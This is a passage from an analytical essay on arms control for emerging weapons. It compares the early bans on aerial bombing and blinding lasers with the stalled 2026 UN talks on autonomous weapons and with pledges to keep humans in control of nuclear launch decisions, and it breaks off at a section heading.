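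*Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, kept by the International Committee of the Red Cross, covers balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", which was broad enough to include aeroplanes that nobody had yet built. But the declaration applied only in wars between its parties, and it lapsed if a non-party joined the war. The Dutch government's list of parties, Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, includes France, Germany, Russia, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Japan, but not Britain, so Britain's entry into any war would have released the parties from the ban.

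The ban ran from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905. Russia and Japan, both parties to it, fought each other in 1904 and 1905, apparently without dropping any bombs from the air. This is weak evidence about the ban's strength, because neither side had aircraft that could have bombed effectively.

### Why the great powers let it lapse

By the time the second Hague conference met in 1907, the French army had a working airship, Count Zeppelin was building larger ones in Germany, and the Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane for more than half an hour. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. United Press Association's *The Peace Convention*, a news report from that August, gives the committee vote as 30 in favour, five against, including France and Russia, and nine abstaining. Germany voted in favour on condition that everyone else agreed, so with France and Russia opposed, its vote did not commit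 it to the ban.

The new declaration was to last until the close of a third peace conference, which never met. It is therefore still formally in force, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. Some delegates had wanted a permanent prohibition. They got only an addition to another treaty, whose rule against bombarding undefended towns now applied to attacks "by whatever means".

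Britain changed its position on the ban between 1899 and 1907, as Sarah Percy of the University of Queensland and Neil Renic describe in *A matter of time* (2025), an article in *International Affairs* about regulating weapons before armies use them. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, the head of the British army, wanted his forces to explore bombing from balloons because better weapons could make up for small numbers. By 1907 the government feared that aircraft would threaten Britain's naval supremacy, and it supported the ban. France, Germany and Italy were making good progress in aviation and opposed it.

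In the introduction to Royse's book, an American naval captain tells a similar story from a century earlier. In 1805 the inventor Robert Fulton blew up a brig with a submarine bomb to impress the British government. Earl St Vincent, a senior admiral, called the prime minister a fool for encouraging a kind of warfare that the power commanding the seas did not want. A state that benefits from the existing balance may support a ban because it expects the new weapon to work. Its support is of limited use, because the states that expect to gain from the weapon have the same information and will not join the ban.

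Royse went further and argued that no state in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. This claim is too strong, and it is hard to disprove because anyone can say afterwards that an abandoned weapon was ineffective. Royse counted the expanding "dum-dum" bullet as ineffective. But the British delegate in 1899 defended it as necessary in colonial wars, and by 1907 Britain had accepted a ban on it to protect its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted to use it.

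### From Tripoli to London

In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions near Tripoli. This was the first successful bombing from an aircraft. It broke no ban, because Italy had never signed the *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) and the Ottoman Empire had signed but not ratified it, according to Overheid.nl.

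German airships began bombing British towns in January 1915, and aeroplanes followed. The raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain, and by the end of the war all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. The declaration again did not apply, because Germany, France and Russia were not parties. The rule against bombing undefended towns applied, but it gave little protection to cities with garrisons, guns or arms factories.

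The ban on aerial bombing therefore failed because states declined to renew it, not because they cheated. Of the four conditions, military value changed the most. Observability stayed high from 1899 to 1915, since anyone could see a bomb fall. In 1907, few states had useful aircraft yet, and few companies had money at stake. Commercial flying became an obstacle later. When the United States proposed abolishing bombers at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, some governments objected that civil aircraft could replace them.

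The case also shows a limit of the simple model of cheating, in which a state gains G only if nobody notices. That assumption fits a secret missile base, which loses much of its value once the other side knows about it, but a bomb does its damage whether or not anyone detects it. For a ban on use, the cheat's average return is therefore closer to G − pL. When p, the chance of detection, is nearly 1, as it was for air raids, the return is about G − L. Better monitoring cannot help then, and the ban holds only if the losses from retaliation and disgrace exceed the gain from the attack. By 1915 the belligerents were already doing each other as much harm as they could, so the threat of retaliation added little to L.

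### Lasers come on the market

In the late twentieth century, armies began using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and some developers saw that a laser could also burn an enemy's retina. Sweden and Switzerland proposed banning blinding lasers at the Red Cross's international conference in 1986 and raised the matter at the UN General Assembly. Most governments did not know about the research and dismissed such weapons as science fiction.

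The ICRC held four meetings of military, medical and legal experts on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum that offers the laser ban as a model for one on autonomous weapons, draws on the records of those meetings. The experts expected blinding lasers to be light and easy to carry, and the ICRC later said one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Police states, criminals and terrorists were expected to have them soon too, and it was thought that advanced armies might keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most.

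Campaigners had no victims of blinding lasers to show, so they used victims of gas from the First World War. A 1994 ICRC pamphlet compared the two weapons, and its publicity used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas. Three specialists had argued in 1992 that many countries still executed people but none blinded them as punishment. Human Rights Watch and organisations for blind people joined the campaign.

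Early in 1995, two types of laser weapon that could be used against people were advertised for sale. China's state arms company Norinco was showing one of them at arms fairs, the ZM-87, whose stated purposes included injuring the enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing limited production of the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System. These developments helped the campaign for a ban, because officials who had thought the problem was decades away could now see such weapons being marketed.

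The United States had resisted a ban, but in 1995 its defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind and supported negotiations. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser shortly before the final talks. States adopted the ban on 13 October 1995 as the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

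### What the protocol allows

The protocol bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other combat functions, and bans their transfer to anyone. Permanent blindness means irreversible vision loss to worse than 20/200, a common threshold for legal blindness.

Most military lasers fall outside this definition. Armies may keep rangefinders and target designators, although both can damage eyes at short range. They may also use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, and high-energy lasers that shoot down drones. Article 3 excludes blindness caused as a side effect of lawful use, including an attack on optical equipment. The ban protects only the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses, so a soldier looking through binoculars or a gunsight has less protection. States must take feasible precautions against blinding people by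 accident. The protocol does not forbid research, production or storage, and it does not provide for inspections.

The American government insisted on some of these limits. Perry's department soon clarified that it wanted to prohibit intentional blinding, not accidental injuries from lasers built for other purposes.

Guide to Humanitarian Law counts 110 parties to the ban on blinding lasers as of July 2024. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined, the United States only in 2009. Human Rights Watch writes that nobody, even outside the treaty, has ever produced the weapons or used them in armed conflict. The claim about production is doubtful, since Norinco reportedly made a small number of ZM-87 lasers before it stopped around 2000. It is more plausible that nobody has used them in war, because doctors can recognise laser burns on a retina and an army that blinded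 many soldiers could hardly have kept it secret.

Isolated injuries are harder to judge. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers near China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, and China denied responsibility. Even if investigators had found the laser, they would have had to show that it was designed to blind permanently, which is hard because the same beam may dazzle a pilot at a great distance and destroy a retina close up.

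### How much did armies give up?

The protocol banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them on the battlefield. When the conference adopted it, China's delegate praised it as the first prohibition of an inhumane weapon before its use, but the 1899 conference had also banned poison-gas shells before anyone had developed them. The laser ban was pre-emptive only in the sense that it came before use, since one product was already on sale and another was close to production. By contrast, nobody had built a weapon for the ocean floor when the superpowers closed it to nuclear arms.

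The armed forces gave up some research money and a weapon with limited advantages. A soldier close enough to be blinded with a portable laser was usually close enough to be shot, and smoke or fog could weaken the beam. As with missiles on the seabed, cheating offered little gain because there was a good lawful substitute, in this case an ordinary gun. A government had to weigh that gain against the disgrace of blinding people and the likelihood that its own troops would be blinded too.

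| | Aerial bombing, 1899 | Aerial bombing, 1907 | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Use obvious | Use obvious | Injuries noticeable, but design purpose hard to prove |
| Military value | Very low | Uncertain and rising | Modest, with good substitutes |
| Capable states | Few, and Britain stayed out | Few, and most stayed out | Potentially many, but the known developers joined |
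| Commercial stakes | Negligible | Small | Low, because other lasers stayed legal |

The laser ban was reached without one of the four conditions, a small number of capable states. Almost any government could eventually have obtained a weapon as cheap as a rifle. According to Human Rights Watch, the prospect of rapid spread helped convince advanced militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. Having few capable states makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but it also lets those states hope to keep the advantage for themselves.

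The clarity of the line mattered less than one might expect. The great powers abandoned the rule "nothing dropped from the air", although it was about as clear as a rule can be. The ban on blinding lasers has held, even though the line between a blinding laser and a dazzler depends on what the designer intended. By Vaynman and Volpe's tests, lasers look like a poor candidate for control, because military and civilian versions are similar and widespread. The most likely reason the ban worked anyway is that no government wanted the weapon enough to exploit the ambiguity.

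Moral revulsion does not distinguish the two cases very well either. Many people thought bombing cities was dishonourable, and during the First World War Lord Derby, a British politician, said that it would be better to lose than to win by Germany's methods. This revulsion lasted for decades but did not stop the raids. It seems to have had more effect against blinding lasers because they had so little military value.

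### The right moment for a ban

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling any new technology. Control is easy early on, when nobody knows enough about the harm to justify it, but slow and expensive by the time the harm is apparent. Renic proposed a solution in ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the organisation's law blog. He thinks the best opportunity for control comes when people expect a battle-ready version soon but nobody has used it, and his main example is blinding lasers.

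The balloon declaration is a problem for this theory. States accepted a ban in 1899, when useful bombing was a distant prospect, and turned against it in 1907, when bombing was close. As a weapon gets closer to working, the danger becomes more credible to everyone, but military planners also see what they would lose under a ban. If the weapon has little value, concern about the danger can prevail, as it did with lasers. If planners see a valuable weapon, waiting may mean missing the only chance to ban it.

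Percy and Renic defend acting early even when the rule fails. They examine explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers, and argue that lawmakers build on earlier law and reason by analogy from it. Their best example is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which 19 European states renounced small exploding projectiles. British factories later produced the dum-dum bullet, which the declaration did not cover because it expanded in the body without exploding. Critics said the bullet broke the declaration's spirit, and at The Hague in 1899 other governments justified banning it with the wording Britain had accepted in 1868.

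They tell a similar but longer story about bombing. Jurists drafted a code of air warfare in 1923 that prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. No government adopted it, but the League of Nations cited it when condemning air raids in Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court relied on it in 1963 when considering the atomic bombings. In 1977 states finally agreed on detailed treaty rules for air attacks on land targets. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues for starting early for another reason. Engineers settle many of a weapon's important features in peacetime, when little of the law of war applies.

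The main objection to early bans is that lawmakers misjudge how technology will develop. The 1899 ban on gas covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread it. It did not cover what German troops did at Ypres in April 1915, when they opened cylinders and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. A rule may also block something harmless or even humane. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, quotes the American naval officer Alfred Mahan, who told the 1899 conference that people had always called new weapons barbarous and had eventually adopted them anyway. Mahan opposed the gas ban partly because nobody could yet show that the shells would be cruel.

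Percy and Renic accept that such mistakes happen and reply that later rules can correct them. The balloon declaration gives them some unexpected support, because its drafters foresaw new kinds of aircraft and wrote a text that covered them. The drafters' mistake was to share Crozier's forecast that bombing would soon become accurate enough to spare civilians. Forty years later, bombers could destroy cities but still could not reliably hit military targets without hitting the houses around them. This mistake shortened the ban, whereas the usual objection is that faulty predictions make bans too broad.

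But later law does not always build on an early success. In 1997, two years after the laser protocol, the ICRC proposed turning the idea behind it into a general test, under which a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if its foreseeable effects include, for example, a specific permanent disability or a wound with no proven treatment. Watts reports that governments objected to judging weapons by their medical effects alone and criticised the data, which came mostly from civilians in Red Cross hospitals. The ICRC had abandoned the project by 2001.

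Measuring success over a century, as Percy and Renic recommend, is also problematic because almost any failed rule will have some successor if one waits long enough, and the successor doesn't help the people bombed in the meantime. The 1977 rules may owe something to the 1899 ban, but they also followed two world wars and the war in Vietnam. By then American aircraft were dropping laser-guided bombs, and armed forces that could hit a bridge without levelling the district around it had less to lose from a rule protecting civilians.

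## Autonomous weapons: negotiating after deployment

Campaigners got blinding lasers banned just as the first ones were coming to market. Diplomats took up autonomous weapons two decades later, when some were already deployed. Warships carried guns that could shoot down incoming missiles without an order for each shot, and Israel had long been selling the Harpy, a small aircraft that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. A freeze on the whole class was therefore never possible, but states could still try to stop autonomy from spreading to new kinds of target, especially people.

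### Thirteen years of talks

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that contains the laser ban. Its parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, after which a review conference set up a formal group of government experts. By 2019 the group had agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans must stay responsible for using them, but neither principle required any army to change what it was doing.

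At the next review conference, in December 2021, the Red Cross and several campaign groups pushed for treaty negotiations. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reports that states agreed only to keep talking. In 2023 states gave the experts three years to draft elements of an "instrument", a word that left open whether the result would be binding.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, describes growing support for a two-tier scheme that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war and restrict all others. States have not agreed on which weapons belong in each tier, or even on what an autonomous weapon is.

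The GGE on LAWS's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rules to cover only systems that do all three, because a looser description might cover ordinary guided missiles. Most others, including Britain, thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would exclude some weapons from the rules. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it. Bruun and colleagues point out that these disputes over wording are about which weapons a future agreement would not cover.

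States also disagreed about whether the law requires "context-appropriate human control and judgment", though most accepted the phrase. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross said the laws of war already require such control by implication. The United States called it useful guidance for obeying the law, but not a legal duty in itself.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which retells a Washington Post investigation, says American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. They removed the requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. The report also lost its references to the design and development of weapons and to explainability and traceability,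 which would help investigators find out why a system chose a target. It kept a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

The loss of "design and development" matters most for a freeze, because rules that apply only to use let every state build the weapon, train with it and store it. The laser protocol has the same gap, but hardly anyone wanted the weapon it covers.

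### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference that had to decide the next step opened on 16 November 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the convention. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, describes a plan from 50 states for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, ending in a draft protocol. But the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

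Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of how the text changed through the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and his account reflects that. The majority began with a binding protocol and retreated to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

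On 21 November the parties adopted that text, which commits them to develop an instrument by consensus over the next two years. It does not settle whether the instrument will be binding or what it will forbid. The experts had been discussing for years which weapons the laws of war forbid and which can be regulated. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the new work should establish this.

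The work now has a purpose and a deadline, so headlines that called the outcome a collapse went too far. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026) but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Three days later its president, Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

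### What the main governments want

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. In December 2025 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that asked states to finish the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution passed 164 to six, with seven abstentions. Russian delegates in Geneva reportedly told others they had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

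The United States voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but against this one. It mostly prefers to let each state control its own weapons under existing law. President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Diplomats nevertheless found the Americans easier to deal with than the Russians in November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), also based on the Guardian, reports that US delegates sought a consensus text while the Russians stalled. The Americans added that Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed human control of such weapons that week.

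China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". China abstained on the 2025 resolution but was reportedly willing to accept a new protocol in November. Its support may mean less than it seems to, because China has defined unacceptable weapons narrowly. Its 2022 working paper described them as lethal, operating without any human involvement, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn on their own beyond what their makers expected. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to it would restrict armies as little as the seabed treaty did.

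India also prefers a narrow definition and doubts whether human control must apply at every stage from design to use. Fortune (2021) listed India among the opponents of new law at the 2021 conference.

On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year. Reports conflict about France and Germany. Both joined the 50-state call for a negotiating mandate in October, but the Guardian, reporting on the final week, listed them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Campaigners and the Red Cross also want a binding treaty soon. The Red Cross's reasons are partly moral. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that better technology cannot fix what is wrong with letting an algorithm decide who dies.

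*Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements on AI* (Tsagas, 2026) explains the deadlock as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would be safer if all held back but fears being the only one that does. This fits the United States and China, which both declined to sign the latest voluntary commitment on military AI. It fits Russia less well, because a state facing a prisoner's dilemma should at least be interested in a deal that binds its rivals, and Russia would not agree even to negotiate.

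### What armed forces already do

Autonomous weapons are easy to confuse with AI targeting software. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target itself, while targeting software suggests targets to people, who then decide whether to attack them with ordinary weapons. The use of targeting software is much better documented.

Ukraine is the main testing ground for the first. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, reports that both sides have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. Usually, a pilot steers by video and picks the target. Jamming often cuts the link as the drone gets close, so software keeps the camera locked on the target and flies the last stretch. Because a person chose the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva description.

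It is unclear how often anyone has gone further. Brazil's delegate told the November conference that autonomous weapons were already in use. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread. NPR described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still in control. These accounts differ partly because of definitions and partly because outsiders have no good way to find out how the weapons are used.

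The controversy in Gaza has been about targeting software. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which rated residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

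The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 was faster. The Washington Post reported, according to IANS, that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bot Mutiny cites media reports that the military wants to reach 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, spending ten minutes reviewing each decision would require about 167 people working without a break, while spending 20 seconds on each would require six. A rule that required only human approval would treat both arrangements alike, because a human would be in charge of every decision in each.

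On the first day of that war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found US forces responsible and had traced the mistake to outdated intelligence from when the building was part of a neighbouring naval base. AI's role is disputed. Members of Congress asked whether targeting software had helped select the school, while sources familiar with the inquiry blamed old data and the people who had failed to check it. Both explanations could be true, since software that uses an old file will repeat its errors, and a faster process leaves less time to catch them.

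A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike, because people had chosen the location the missile flew to. The human review provision that the experts deleted in September is more relevant, although a reviewer looking at the same outdated file might also have approved the strike.

The Pentagon is reworking its 2023 directive, which requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Trump ordered the update in June 2026, but IANS reported in late September that the Pentagon had not yet released it. The department has also set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny. Scharre and Lamberth argued for banning weapons early, while no office in the defence ministry exists to defend them. That advantage seems to be disappearing in the United States.

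### The same drone with different software

The main obstacle to checking a ban is that autonomy is a way of operating a weapon. Consider a small attack drone with a camera, a processor and a radio, which can work in three ways:

1. A pilot watches the video and steers all the way to the target.
2. The pilot marks a target, and software follows it and completes the attack.
3. Software searches an area and attacks the first object that matches a stored category, such as "tank" or "person".

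Most proposed bans would aim at the third. The second and third can use identical hardware, and their programs may differ only in whether the drone waits for someone to confirm the target. Examining the aircraft would not reveal this difference. An inspector who read the code would still have to establish that every drone in the arsenal was running it, and a soldier could load another version the next day.

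Governments also have a good reason to keep the code secret. Anyone who knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise a tank or build a decoy. This is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Observers on the battlefield also struggle to tell whether a drone is choosing its own target. A drone that attacks without a radio signal may be doing so, but it may also be trailing a fibre-optic cable, flying to fixed coordinates or following a target that its pilot marked before the link failed. In 2021, UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that an operator has to choose the target. Investigators have never publicly established whether the drones chose their own targets, or whether they killed anyone on their own.

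The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. An army would record the video, sensor data and operator's commands for every attack. It would keep each record secret but deposit a short digital fingerprint, computed from the record, with a treaty body. If someone later questioned a strike, the army would hand over that one record, and inspectors would check it against the fingerprint, which would not match if anyone had altered the record.

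This would reveal far less than opening the code. But a fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the record after depositing it, not that the record was accurate to begin with or that the army logged every attack. The scheme would be more useful to a government trying to clear itself of an accusation than to anyone trying to catch a violation.

States can also learn about autonomous weapons without inspections, and some of the other sources work. Companies advertise what their drones can do, soldiers talk to journalists, and enemies take apart crashed drones. Lavender is publicly known because officers described it. A large programme to build fully autonomous weapons would probably be exposed in one of these ways, even if nobody could prove what happened in a particular strike. But exposure would be much more likely in a country with a free press, so the United States could reasonably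 expect a ban to bind it more tightly than Russia or China. Admiral Burke made a similar complaint about the Soviets and Antarctica in 1958, but under the Antarctic Treaty any party could send an observer to check.

### What autonomy adds

The military value of autonomy depends on what it replaces. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that software guiding a drone through its final approach raises the share of successful attacks in Ukraine from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If a drone costs $500 and the software adds $100, raising the success rate from 15% to 75% would cut the drone cost per hit from about $3,300 to $800.

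That is an enormous gain, but most of it comes from the second way of operating, in which a person still picks the target, and a ban on the third would leave that legal. In the simple model of cheating, G is the extra benefit over the best lawful alternative, which is very good here. The alternative will be worse in some situations. A drone hunting far behind enemy lines may have no link through which a pilot could mark a target. One pilot can handle only a few aircraft, so an army that wants to send thousands at once has to let software choose the targets. Defending against such an attack is even harder for humans because they may have only seconds to react, which is why warships had automatic guns long before AI became a concern.

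The value of full autonomy is therefore smaller than enthusiasts suggest, but it is positive and probably rising. In this respect, autonomous weapons in 2026 are closer to bombing aircraft in 1907 than to blinding lasers in 1995. L, the loss from being caught, does little to deter their use, because a state fighting for survival against an enemy that also uses them will not give up much to avoid criticism.

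### Who can build one, and from what

Only two states were capable of seriously violating the seabed treaty, and twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty. There is no agreed equivalent count for autonomous weapons, but any reasonable one is far higher. A 2017 SIPRI survey found that at least 89 countries had air-defence systems with an automatic mode. Most bought them abroad, so the figure shows how many countries own such systems, not how many can build them. The distinction hardly matters for small drones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors can buy autonomous weapons or make their own.

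She has an interest in stressing the danger, but the availability of parts supports her claim. A basic attack drone needs a frame, motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board that keeps it level. Factories, most of them Chinese, make these parts for hobbyists, film crews and farmers. Free software can fly the aircraft. The Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025 used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that began as a hobby project. To recognise targets, a builder can add a small computer of the kind sold for robots and security cameras. Ukrainian investigators have found such computers, made by the American firm Nvidia, in Russian drones despite export controls.

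This market does little damage to the fourth condition compared with the others. A treaty that banned a way of using drones would not restrict the trade in motors, cameras and chips, just as the laser protocol did not restrict rangefinders. The companies that could lose business are those that sell autonomy to armed forces, and their business is growing. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. The civilian trade mainly weakens the other conditions, because it puts the weapon within reach of almost everyone and makes preparations to build one look like ordinary purchases.

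### A ban on weapons that target people

One reply is that a treaty need not ban all autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting only those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It would allow others, with limits on where, for how long and against what they operate. States could therefore keep most of the autonomous weapons they already own, including air-defence guns and missiles that home in on radars.

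The legal argument against autonomous weapons is also strongest when the targets are people. A radar or a warship is a military target because of what it is, and a sensor can recognise it. Whether soldiers may shoot a person depends on what that person is doing. A fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is protected, and a farmer with a rifle may not be a fighter. Software that recognises human bodies very well could still be bad at telling these cases apart.

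Critics can fairly object that the ban would be hard to apply. Tanks and trucks have people in them, so negotiators would have to decide whether a drone that attacks a truck is targeting its driver. The ban would also leave the verification problem unsolved, because a software change could switch a weapon's stored target category from "vehicle" to "person". People are also important targets, as much of the drone war in Ukraine consists of hunting individual soldiers.

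On balance, this still looks like the most promising line. The blinding-laser ban shows that states can accept an ambiguous definition and no inspections if they have another way to do the job, and a drone whose pilot picks the target usually gives them one. A ban along this line would depend more on restraint than on checking, and it would be most fragile where jamming cuts pilots off from their drones. States would also have to agree on it soon, while their forces still rely on pilots.

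### A treaty without the major powers

The second reply is to move the negotiations out of Geneva. Amnesty International UK argued after the 2021 conference that a few powerful states were blocking a majority, much as they had before the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. After the November 2026 decision, Løvold wrote that states serious about the problem would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Willing states could turn to the General Assembly, which decides by majority, or negotiate on their own.

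Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these don't explode at first and kill civilians years later. In November 2006, the parties to the CCW would not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, and it took effect in August 2010. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join.

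By the end of 2023, the states that joined the convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing about 179 million smaller explosives. Researchers who monitor the convention have recorded no use by any party since its adoption. The convention probably also influenced some outsiders. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, after years of pressure from investors and campaigners and a pause in sales to Saudi Arabia. The convention's supporters also stopped a weaker agreement in 2011, when about 50 states blocked a US-backed CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. They objected because it would have given newer ones legal approval.

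The Convention on Cluster Munitions did not stop the states that most wanted the weapon. Syria's government used cluster munitions throughout its civil war, and Russia and Ukraine have both used them since 2022. The United States had planned to give up most of its stock by 2018 but dropped the plan in 2017, and from July 2023 it sent cluster shells to Ukraine. Some governments that had accepted weapons bans in peacetime withdrew when war seemed likely. Lithuania, which feared a Russian attack, left the convention in March 2025, the first country to do so. Five European states near Russia, including Lithuania, then left the landmine treaty.

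The convention's definition of a cluster munition exempts weapons that contain fewer than ten explosives if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or disable it if it fails. The exemption protected European anti-tank shells that release explosives to search for a vehicle as they fall. In 2008, negotiators therefore treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a safety feature, because it left fewer duds in the ground. Supporters of autonomous weapons similarly argue today that better sensors could spare civilians.

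A comparable treaty on autonomous weapons could bind some serious arms producers, especially if France, Germany and Italy joined. It would give their companies a clear rule and might make other governments hesitate. But the cluster munitions treaty got much of its influence from physical evidence. Campaigners could photograph unexploded bomblets in fields, count the victims and often identify the manufacturer from the bomblets' shapes and markings. After a drone strike, investigators may find only a hobby-shop motor and a burnt circuit board, which don't show whether a person chose the target.

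## AI in nuclear launch decisions: a narrow promise

Autonomous drones are hard to ban because many armies want them and almost anyone can buy the parts. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has publicly said it wants AI to decide when to use them. A promise to leave that decision to people therefore resembles the seabed treaty, in which the superpowers gave up a way of basing missiles that neither wanted. But this promise is much harder to check than the seabed treaty, and a frightened government might have a reason to break it.

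### Who has promised what

The United States, Britain and France made the first commitments in 2022, when they told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that people would stay in control of nuclear decisions. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes the British and French wording: "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that the Biden administration repeated the US version in October 2024.

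On 16 November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and reached a narrower agreement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before, but that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. When a reporter noted that China had recently refused to sign a similar text in Seoul, Sullivan would not explain the change. He also had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would honour the agreement.

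Russia has made no comparable pledge. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but that does not rule out an automatic system that the president switches on.

| Statement | What people must control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
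| UN General Assembly, 2025 | The whole system of nuclear command, control and communications |

### Why the nuclear states voted no

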